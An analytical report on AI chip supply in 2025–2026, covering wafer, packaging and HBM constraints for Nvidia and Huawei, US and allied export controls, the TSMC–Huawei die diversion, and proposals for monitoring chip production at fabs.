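Nvidia probably needed about 26,000 wafers a month in 2026 for the main dies of its AI chips, less than a tenth of the wafers TSMC could start at 5 nm and 3 nm. The same fabs also make chips for phones, PCs and network equipment, so their capacity is a poor guide to how much AI computing power they produce. A better estimate also accounts for die size, the share of dies that work, and the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

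### AI's share of wafers, packaging and memory

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its 3–5 nm logic wafers. A later version, in Epoch AI's methodology, has slightly lower figures for packaging and logic.

| Input | Share used in 2025, first estimate | Later estimate | The four companies' spending |
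|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | About 12% | About 10% | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | Over 90% | About 87% | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | Over 90% | About 90% | $31.5 billion |

Logic was the easiest of these inputs to get more of. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), AI companies could outbid other buyers for wafers, but they usually had to wait for new capacity to get more packaging or memory.

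The estimate starts from the number of chips each company sold, which Epoch AI works out mainly from revenue and average prices. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, and converts the total into wafers:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

Similar formulas give the packaging wafers and memory needed. Epoch AI then compares these needs with world supply. It estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue at each node by a wafer price and adding about a tenth for other manufacturers. For packaging, it uses capacity figures from the trade press, and for HBM, the memory maker Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market. It also accounts for the roughly ten weeks between a logic die leaving the fab and the finished chip being sold.

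Epoch AI assumes that a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000. At $25,000, the estimate of TSMC's total supply of 3–5 nm wafers would be only about 7% smaller, and the four companies' share would rise from 10% to 11%. The contrast between logic and the other two inputs doesn't depend on the exact price.

The tightest input changed from CoWoS packaging to HBM during 2025. The four companies used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the start of the year, then 83–86% for the rest of it as TSMC added more. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

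In 2026 wafers became scarce too, as the main AI chips moved from 5 nm-class processes to 3 nm. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output that year and 86% in 2027. These shares leave out 5 nm wafers and include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%.

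Packaging was still in short supply in July, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, and in September, as Chen reported. Chiam and colleagues had thought in March that packaging was becoming less of a constraint.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

The usual estimate, which *SIAM* (2021), a paper on chip design, gives in a slightly different form, is:

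N = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

N is the number of whole dies on a wafer, d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, N = 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65. Dies can't get much larger because a standard lithography machine exposes a field of 33 × 26 mm, or 858 mm², according to *CATCH* (2025), a paper on chip costs.

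The formula is approximate. It gives about 63 dies per wafer for Nvidia's 814 mm² H100, while *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) counts 72.

### How many of the dies work

For randomly scattered defects, the simple yield model is:

Y = e^(−AD)

The share of dies that work is Y = e^(−AD), where A is the area of a die and D is the density of defects. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives a defect density of 0.09 per square centimetre for TSMC's 7 nm process. At that density, the yield for an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die is e^(−0.72), or 49%.

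Real yields are often better than this model predicts. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* explains that defects tend to cluster, so several may land on one die and leave its neighbours intact. The negative binomial model, which *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses for AI chips, allows for this:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

A smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 3, an illustrative value, the yield in the example rises from 49% to 52%. The choice of model matters more for a process with more defects. In Epoch AI's example of a Chinese phone chip, allowing for clustering raises the estimated yield of an 800 mm² die from 12% to 19%.

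Chipmakers can also sell some defective dies, because a large AI processor repeats the same core many times and they can switch off a faulty one. It is therefore reasonable to assume that 60% of TSMC's 800 mm² dies are usable, which is within the 50–85% range that Epoch AI considers typical of advanced processes. Packaging adds little to the losses, since *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports a packaging yield above 98%.

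### How many wafers Nvidia needs

If 60% of the 65 candidate dies on a wafer are usable, the wafer yields 39 good dies. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips each use two large dies, so one wafer is enough for about 19 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At 19 chips per wafer, Nvidia would need about 310,000 wafers a year, or 26,000 a month. It would need about 30,000 a month if only half the dies were usable, and about 19,000 if 80% were. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs could start at least 280,000 wafers a month at 5 nm and 3 nm by the end of the year. An average phase of Fab 18 could make all of Nvidia's main dies.

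A complete AI system needs more wafers than this. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the year's 437,000 smartphone wafers at 3 nm to AI would allow about 0.7 million more Rubin chips, or about six per wafer instead of 19. They don't break the figure down, but they note that Rubin systems also use 3 nm for their central processors and network switches, and Rubin has input and output circuits on separate dies. At that rate, 5.9 million chips would need about 77,000 wafers a month. The true figure for 2026 should be lower, because Nvidia was still selling more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips.

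The same chips take up a much larger share of packaging capacity. A CoWoS wafer carries the interposers that connect the dies to the memory. Each interposer must hold two 800 mm² dies and eight 121 mm² memory stacks, so it needs an area of at least 2,568 mm², and the formula gives about 14 interposers per wafer. Nvidia would then need about 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month, or 35–40% of TSMC's average capacity in 2026.

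### How many wafers Huawei needs

Huawei's Ascend 950 also has two main dies, but each is only about 400 mm², so about 143 fit on a wafer. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, 35% of them would work, enough for 25 chips.

A Huawei wafer can yield more chips than an Nvidia wafer, but those chips provide much less computing power in total. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one H100.

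| Estimate for 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 3.9 | 0.6 |

Huawei's Ascend 950 is rated at about half the performance of an Nvidia H100, so a wafer of them provides about 13 H100-equivalents, compared with about 75 for a wafer of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks the real gap is larger than these ratings suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature and uses less of each chip's computing power.

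About 1.07 million of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950s, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month. The other 430,000 are older Ascend 910Cs, which have two dies of about 665 mm² each. At the same defect density, a wafer provides enough dies for only seven 910Cs, so they would take about 5,100 wafers a month if SMIC made all the dies. Some of the dies came from a stockpile made by TSMC, so SMIC needed fewer wafers than that.

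SMIC would therefore need to supply fewer than 9,000 wafers a month, compared with an estimated advanced capacity of 20,000–60,000. Both the yield and the capacity are uncertain, and Huawei's phone chips also use wafers from the same lines. If yields were half as high and capacity were near 20,000, wafers would be scarce as well.

### Why memory limits Huawei

China makes very little HBM, and US export controls have cut off most foreign supply. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the number of chips each source of HBM could support.

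| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese-made HBM is enough for only 16% of these chips, but China also had a much larger stockpile of foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained 13 million stacks, mostly just before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would be enough for 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

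Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, but the two aren't independent, because Epoch AI bases its model on estimates of CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' report.

Huawei can partly avoid the shortage by using other memory, as it does in the 950PR. That memory is slower, so the 950PR moves data to and from memory at half the rate of the 910C. The chip suits the first stage of answering a query, when the model processes the whole prompt and does many calculations for each byte it moves. Generating the answer depends more on memory speed, so Huawei reserves its HBM for that stage.

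Smaller Chinese designers, which compete for the SMIC capacity that Huawei leaves, may still be short of wafers. Wafers and chip design should also matter more to Huawei as CXMT expands. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as China supplies to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the computing power per gigabyte of Nvidia's chips should grow from nearly 3 times that of Huawei's to 9 times. If Huawei responded by putting more logic in each chip, SMIC's wafers could become the limit.

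### Where packaging and memory come from

| Input | Main manufacturers | Main locations |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Other advanced packaging | ASE, Amkor, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Malaysia |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| HBM | Micron | Taiwan and Japan |
| Chinese HBM | CXMT, XMC | Hefei and Wuhan |

Tom's Hardware lists 11 TSMC packaging plants in Taiwan: four in Tainan, three in Zhunan, and one each in Hsinchu, Longtan, Taichung and Chiayi. AP8, one of the Tainan plants and a former display factory, was due to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026.

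Epoch AI puts TSMC's total CoWoS capacity at 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. A newer Taiwanese trade press report, carried in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), puts it above 130,000. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that monthly output will reach at least 200,000 wafers in 2027, though equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive after it is ordered.

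Companies other than TSMC also package AI chips. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC has outsourced some CoWoS packaging to ASE and Amkor, and that Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's alternative, EMIB, to different degrees. For HBM, there are fewer alternatives to the three main suppliers.

### Counting and limiting AI chips

The number of AI chips that a company or country can make depends on whichever input runs out first:

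AI chips = the smallest of (logic wafers × chips per wafer), (packaging wafers × packages per wafer) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

For 2025, packaging and memory data give a much more precise count of AI chips than logic wafers do. The four American companies used only about 10% of leading-edge wafers, so an analyst who failed to account for 5% of the world's supply could miss AI chips equal to half of those companies' output. The same 5% error in HBM would miss only about one-eighteenth of their output.

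HBM figures have already pointed to one large diversion. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not trace 36% of the world's HBM to the four companies, which fits reports that Chinese buyers were stockpiling before the US controls. The untraced share fell to 15% in the next quarter. Epoch AI warns that this share also includes purchases by other designers, unused capacity and errors in its own estimates, so a high share is only a reason to investigate.

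Stockpiles also make it harder to estimate chip output from memory output. Huawei was still building processors in 2026 with HBM bought in 2024, so the amount of HBM made in a year doesn't limit how many chips can be made that year. An HBM count also leaves out chips that use other kinds of memory, such as the 950PR.

A limit on total wafer production would be an imprecise way to restrict AI chips. AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers, so much of the shortage would fall on phones. Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) affect AI chips more directly, because AI chips use almost all of it. Wafer counts will become a better guide to AI chip production if AI does take 86% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027, because far fewer of those wafers will go into other products.

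## What the concentration means for export controls

The United States can stop Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made in Taiwan, because TSMC's fabs depend on American machines. Together with the Netherlands and Japan, it can also deny Chinese fabs the machines they would need to catch up. These controls have helped keep China well behind in both the quality and quantity of its AI chips, but Chinese output is still growing. The controls failed badly at least once, when TSMC made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei.

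### How a few governments can deny a technology

A government can deny a product to a rival if it can influence nearly every supplier and the rival can't soon make the product itself. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their equipment from the same few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting a chip's layers. Tokyo Electron in Japan makes most of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist.

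The United States can also act alone, through the foreign direct product rule. The rule can bring a product made abroad under US export law if the product, the plant that made it, or a major part of that plant is the direct product of certain American technology or software. An etching machine from California can therefore bring a Taiwanese fab's output under American law, even if no American company designs, buys or handles the chips. Foreign chipmakers comply because they could otherwise lose access to American tools, parts and software.

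Governments use this power in three ways.

| Control | What it denies | Plants it acts through | Governments that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| On finished chips | AI chips above a performance limit | Mainly TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and Arizona, which make the dies for Nvidia and AMD | United States |
| On foundry services | Manufacture of a customer's own design | TSMC's, Samsung's and Intel's fabs | United States, Taiwan, South Korea |
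| On equipment | Machines, parts and servicing | SMIC's plants in Shanghai and Beijing, Hua Hong's Fab 6 | United States, Netherlands, Japan |

Controls on finished chips are the hardest to enforce, because millions of small, valuable products pass through many resellers and data centres. Controls on foundry orders are easier because only a few foundries need watching, but each foundry must know who is really behind an order. Lithography machines are much harder to hide than chips, since the largest are about the size of a bus and need the manufacturer's engineers to install them. But equipment bans work slowly, because a fab can keep using the machines it already has.

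A ban on finished chips also sends business to SMIC, because Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips order more from Chinese designers, who have SMIC make them. Without limits on equipment, that revenue would help pay for SMIC's expansion.

### The rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC

In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a special licence to receive goods covered by US export law. TSMC could still supply Huawei, because chips made in Taiwan contained too little American content to be covered.

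The Commerce Department closed this gap in May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign fabs made with American tools. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In August, the department extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so Huawei couldn't buy a comparable phone processor from another TSMC customer. TSMC shipped its last chips to Huawei that September.

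TSMC lost Huawei, which had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019, but other customers soon took up the capacity. Huawei has not regained the technology it lost. Its flagship phone in 2020 had a 5 nm processor made by TSMC, while the Kirin 9030, five years later, uses SMIC's less dense N+3 process.

### Chip and equipment rules since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the United States extended its controls from Huawei to China as a whole. Exporters now needed a licence to ship chips above a performance limit to China, or to ship equipment to Chinese fabs making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to support such fabs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, reasoned that exceeding its limits without American technology would be "extremely challenging".

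The first limits covered both computing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections, and the agency learned that some chips below the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. In October 2023 it dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

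An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, and a lower limit applies to chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. The 2023 rule also required licences for exports to about 40 more countries, to make it harder for chips to reach China through them.

In December 2024 the agency extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of equipment. It also wrote new foreign direct product rules that require an American licence for some machines made outside the United States.

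The chip limits have since loosened in practice. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the United States still allows Nvidia's H200, the generation before Blackwell, into China case by case. TSMC makes the H200's main die, so a Chinese company that can't have its own AI processor made at TSMC may still be able to buy one that TSMC made for Nvidia.

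### The lithography bans

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, when it let ASML's licence to ship one to SMIC expire. For years, SMIC could still buy ASML's best DUV machines.

In early 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on limiting exports of chipmaking equipment. From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion DUV machines, and a year later the Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography machines.

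The United States needed allied governments to cooperate because a ban on American tools alone would have let foreign toolmakers take over some of the sales. No American company makes lithography machines comparable to ASML's, but ASML builds important parts of its light sources in San Diego, which gives Washington a legal basis for applying its own rules to the machines. In late 2026, the allies disagree about whether Washington should apply them.

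### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung makes NAND memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes 16 nm and 28 nm logic in Nanjing. All of these plants need equipment that the United States restricts, although none is a leading-edge logic fab.

The United States first gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC an open-ended exemption for these plants, called validated end-user status, which let them import most American tools without separate licences. In 2025 it withdrew that status, effective at the end of the year, and then approved annual licences for 2026. The companies can keep the plants running, but they have to reapply each year. This gives the United States recurring leverage over them and makes it risky for them to plan upgrades that take several years.

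### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. Some earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer. TSMC then informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered matching chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that the chips Sophgo ordered also closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the 2020 ban. Sophgo denied any links to Huawei.

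The usual estimate of the number of dies comes from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025. Unnamed government officials told the think tank that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei had all of them. According to an article reposted on SemiWiki, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo and received around 2.9 million dies.

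Patel's two numbers are consistent. TSMC earns $8,300–9,200 for a 7 nm-class wafer, so $500 million pays for about 54,000–60,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², so 60–67% of the dies would have had to work to reach 2.9 million, which is a normal yield for TSMC. This doesn't confirm the total, since both numbers come from the same analyst. The two estimates may both be right, because 2.9 million is "more than 2 million".

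TSMC's Fab 15 could make that many wafers in less than two weeks at its 2026 rate. At the yields assumed earlier, SMIC would need about 140,000–200,000 wafers to make 2–2.9 million such dies, which would take up its entire advanced capacity for two to ten months. Each Ascend 910C, the successor to the 910B, uses two of the dies, so the supply was enough for 1 million to 1.45 million processors.

Huawei's supply of TSMC dies lasted well beyond the cut-off. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. An estimate of SMIC's output based on Huawei's AI chip sales would therefore have included wafers that came from Taiwan.

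China later put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List because of the firm's reporting on the case, according to American Affairs, a policy journal. The listing may discourage other firms from publishing similar findings.

TSMC's legal risk was modest compared with its income. The maximum civil fine under US export law is twice the value of the transaction, or about $1 billion on Patel's estimate. TSMC made that much operating profit about every four days in the second quarter of 2026. Losing access to American equipment would hurt it far more, but the United States could hardly impose that penalty without cutting off chip supplies to Nvidia and Apple.

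### The January 2025 foundry rule

The US government first responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made at 7 nm or finer. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the general rule and added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List.

Until then, foundries had relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip. The agency had told foundries to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it found that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limit. If another company packaged the chip, the foundry might not see the finished product.

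The new rule presumes that any "advanced-node" logic chip (roughly 16/14 nm or finer) is a restricted AI chip. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) gives three ways to overcome this presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the number of transistors.
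- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

For the second and third routes, the finished chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. An H100 has 80 billion, and a high-end phone processor has around 20 billion, so the rule doesn't restrict most phone chips.

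The agency's first list of approved designers included Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Other designers from Taiwan and most US allies could qualify as "authorised" if they agreed to give the foundry more information. Every quarter, the foundry must report to the government who each authorised designer is, which products it bought and how many. Since April 13, 2026, authorised designers have also had to apply for approved status, and they lose their authorised status 180 days after applying.

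This replaces one promise from an unknown customer with checks by companies that the government has vetted. It can work because only a few foundries make such chips. If fifty companies could make them, the agency would have to check fifty sets of reports, and a banned customer could much more easily find a careless or hostile foundry.

### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan has its own reasons to keep technology from China, and some of its controls predate the American ones. It reviews its chipmakers' investments in China. In December 2023 it added chip manufacturing technology at 14 nm and finer to a list of core technologies. Stealing such technology for a foreign power can carry a sentence of up to 12 years in prison.

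These measures protect TSMC's know-how more than they restrict its sales. In June 2025, after the Sophgo case, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted organisations, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to export strategic goods to them. This changed little for TSMC, because American rules already barred it from making advanced chips for Huawei. The permit requirement matters more for Taiwanese suppliers of materials, parts and construction services, whose products may not depend on American technology.

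Taiwan's limit on taking the newest processes to Arizona is also an export control, in this case on an ally.

### The state of play in December 2026

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a licence to supply chips to such data centres. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "AI".

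The licence requirement applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, provides companies from China or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. The clusters that train leading AI models are far larger, so the rule covers many customers besides the largest. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

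The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies can still receive chips there if the exporter reports the sale. It affects foundries too, because a chip designer now has fewer ways to show that its chip is unrestricted if it or its parent company is based in a country where AI chip sales need a licence. The rule also contains claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

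Congress was preparing to go further. On December 8, the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defence bill with identical versions of three export control measures (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*).

| Bill | Control | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Finished chips | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
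| Chip Security Act | Finished chips | Gives the Commerce Department a year to require proof, such as audits or location checks, that exported chips have not been smuggled |
| MATCH Act | Equipment | Gives allies 150 days to match US controls before US rules apply to their companies' machines |

Neither chamber had voted on the final text by December 9. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) described the bills as on track to pass within days. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied with White House backing to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. Support grew in late 2026 after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

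The MATCH Act matters most to the geography of chipmaking because it would affect what Chinese plants can make. It would require licences for servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories, including machines already installed. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so refusing those licences could gradually reduce SMIC's existing capacity, while a ban on new machines only limits growth. Foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years.

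Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said lawmakers had softened the proposed China chip restrictions (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). He said the softened version would still bar the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies can currently export to China.

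The 150-day period may be needed for diplomacy, but it also gives Chinese fabs time to buy equipment. If the bill becomes law in late December and the period starts then, it will end in late May 2027. Chinese companies stockpiled memory and tools before earlier restrictions took effect, so a rise in equipment sales to China in early 2027 could reflect stockpiling rather than faster expansion.

### Do the controls work?

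One argument for the controls, made by the Council on Foreign Relations, is that they close TSMC and other foreign fabs to Chinese AI chip designers and so force all of that production into plants in China, which have much weaker technology. The Council cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The gap in total output is far larger, as Huawei is expected to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

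The gap in installed chips is smaller because China has also imported and smuggled foreign ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. These are counts of chips, so the gap in computing power was larger.

Critics reply that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it had lacked. The RealClearMarkets opinion article *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025) argued that "Washington woke the dragon". It predicted that Huawei would produce 5 million 910C-class chips a year by 2026, and said that SMIC was making all of Huawei's AI chips with a nearly self-sufficient supply chain.

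Both claims now look wrong. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, less than a third of the forecast. The supply chain was not self-sufficient either. Six days before the article appeared, TechInsights had reported that the 910C contained TSMC dies and Korean memory.

But the critics' underlying argument has more support. SMIC can't meet all the demand for its 7 nm lines, and Chinese toolmakers now sell to companies that once preferred foreign machines. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2020. The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips while making lithography, the industry's most difficult step, much harder. Through 2026 the equipment limits have mattered more than the added demand, but a working Chinese EUV machine would change that.

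Export controls have a weaker effect on China's AI than on its chips. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, finds that Chinese developers are closing in on the United States in AI models, even though hardware problems hold back wider use. Better algorithms, rented computing power and stockpiled chips help them manage with fewer domestically made chips, so a lead in fabs is not enough to keep China from building good models.

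Smuggling further reduces the effect of export controls. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. The charges don't show what share of smuggling goes undetected.

Lost sales are the most direct cost to the countries that impose controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the United States began to require licences in April 2025 for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Lower sales would normally also leave less money for research. In 2026 the cost was smaller than it looked, because TSMC's leading-edge lines were full and Nvidia had other buyers for almost anything it could make. The cost would be larger in a downturn, when Chinese orders could fill idle capacity.

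CSIS's March 2025 paper concludes that the controls can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts". They have succeeded by that standard so far, but not if the aim was to stop China from making advanced chips at all.

### How leverage would change if the fabs moved

Moving production to Arizona would add little to America's power to deny chips to China. The foreign direct product rule already covers TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, and a fab in Phoenix uses the same machines. But the United States would have more direct means of enforcement, such as inspections and subpoenas, and would depend less on Taiwan's cooperation.

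More fabs in Arizona would help most in a crisis. Denying chips to China gives the United States an advantage only while American buyers can still get them, and a blockade of Taiwan would cut off both countries. China would still have chips from SMIC, so the American lead in new chips could shrink within months. The additional Arizona fabs would limit that loss, provided they could also package the chips and obtain enough memory.

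Spreading production among more companies would make foundry controls harder to run, because each new foundry would also have to identify its customers correctly, and one short of orders might be less careful than TSMC. It would not end the controls, because Intel, Samsung, Rapidus and perhaps Terafab all depend on American, Dutch and Japanese tools.

Growth in China's chip production would weaken the controls more. If SMIC and Hua Hong could meet Chinese demand, bans on selling China foreign chips and foundry services would lose most of their effect, and only the equipment controls would still matter.

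That point is still some way off. At current yields and chip designs, a wafer of Huawei's Ascend 950s provides about 13 H100-equivalents, while a wafer of Nvidia's chips provides about 75. Even if China reached its goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month, used all of them for AI and found enough memory, the computing power would equal that of about 17,000 wafers of Nvidia chips a month, compared with the roughly 26,000 a month that Nvidia alone needed in 2026.

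Frequent use can also weaken the foreign direct product rule. A toolmaker that wants to sell to China without US permission has a reason to replace American parts, and a fab that used no American technology would be outside the rule. Neither is realistic at the leading edge today, but each new restriction increases the incentive to try.

### What the allies gain and lose

The Netherlands has a stronger position than its size suggests, because no one can build a normal 5 nm fab without ASML. It also bears much of the cost of export controls, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The Dutch government has accepted controls that it writes itself, but it calls the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the bill goes "way too far" and flew to Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. Once American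 rules apply to ASML directly, the Dutch can no longer use their cooperation to bargain.

ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation, Stan reports. As a seller, ASML has an obvious interest in making that argument, but retaliation is a real risk. China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, days after the Dutch published their 2023 rules. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

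South Korea benefits from the controls because they hold back its Chinese rivals in memory, such as CXMT, which would compete more strongly with Samsung and SK Hynix if it could buy the best equipment. But the two Korean companies have also lost Chinese customers for HBM, and they depend on American licences to run their plants in China. The MATCH Act would exempt foreign-owned fabs from its new limits, but would not necessarily protect them from changes to the annual licences.

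Taiwan's gains from the export controls are mostly strategic. The controls keep China from obtaining TSMC's technology, and the shortage of leading-edge capacity has made the lost Chinese orders easy to replace. But they also weaken the silicon shield by making China less dependent on Taiwanese fabs. If more production also moves to Arizona, Taiwan will have less influence over controls that still affect its largest company.

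## How to monitor production at known fabs

No international body counts the AI chips that the world's fabs make. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, mostly as part of possible agreements between governments to limit the training of very powerful AI systems. Monitors would have to find out how many AI chips each fab makes, what kind they are, and where they go, even when the host government might be helping the fab to cheat.

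US law already requires foundries to report some of their customers' orders each quarter, but those reports go to one government and depend on the foundries' honesty. An agreement between rival governments would need evidence that both sides could check.

Monitoring production is conceivable because there are so few fabs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration an asset and urges governments to allow chipmaking equipment only into places likely to accept future verification.

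Most proposals emphasize tracking chips over inspecting fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include fab inspections.

### Declaring fabs and equipment

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed design for monitoring fabs. It adapts methods that inspectors have used for nuclear material and missiles. Each state would first declare its advanced fabs, the chipmaking machines inside them and the AI chips they produce, which would give inspectors a list to check. The declaration alone would reveal a lot in China, where SMIC doesn't identify its advanced plants.

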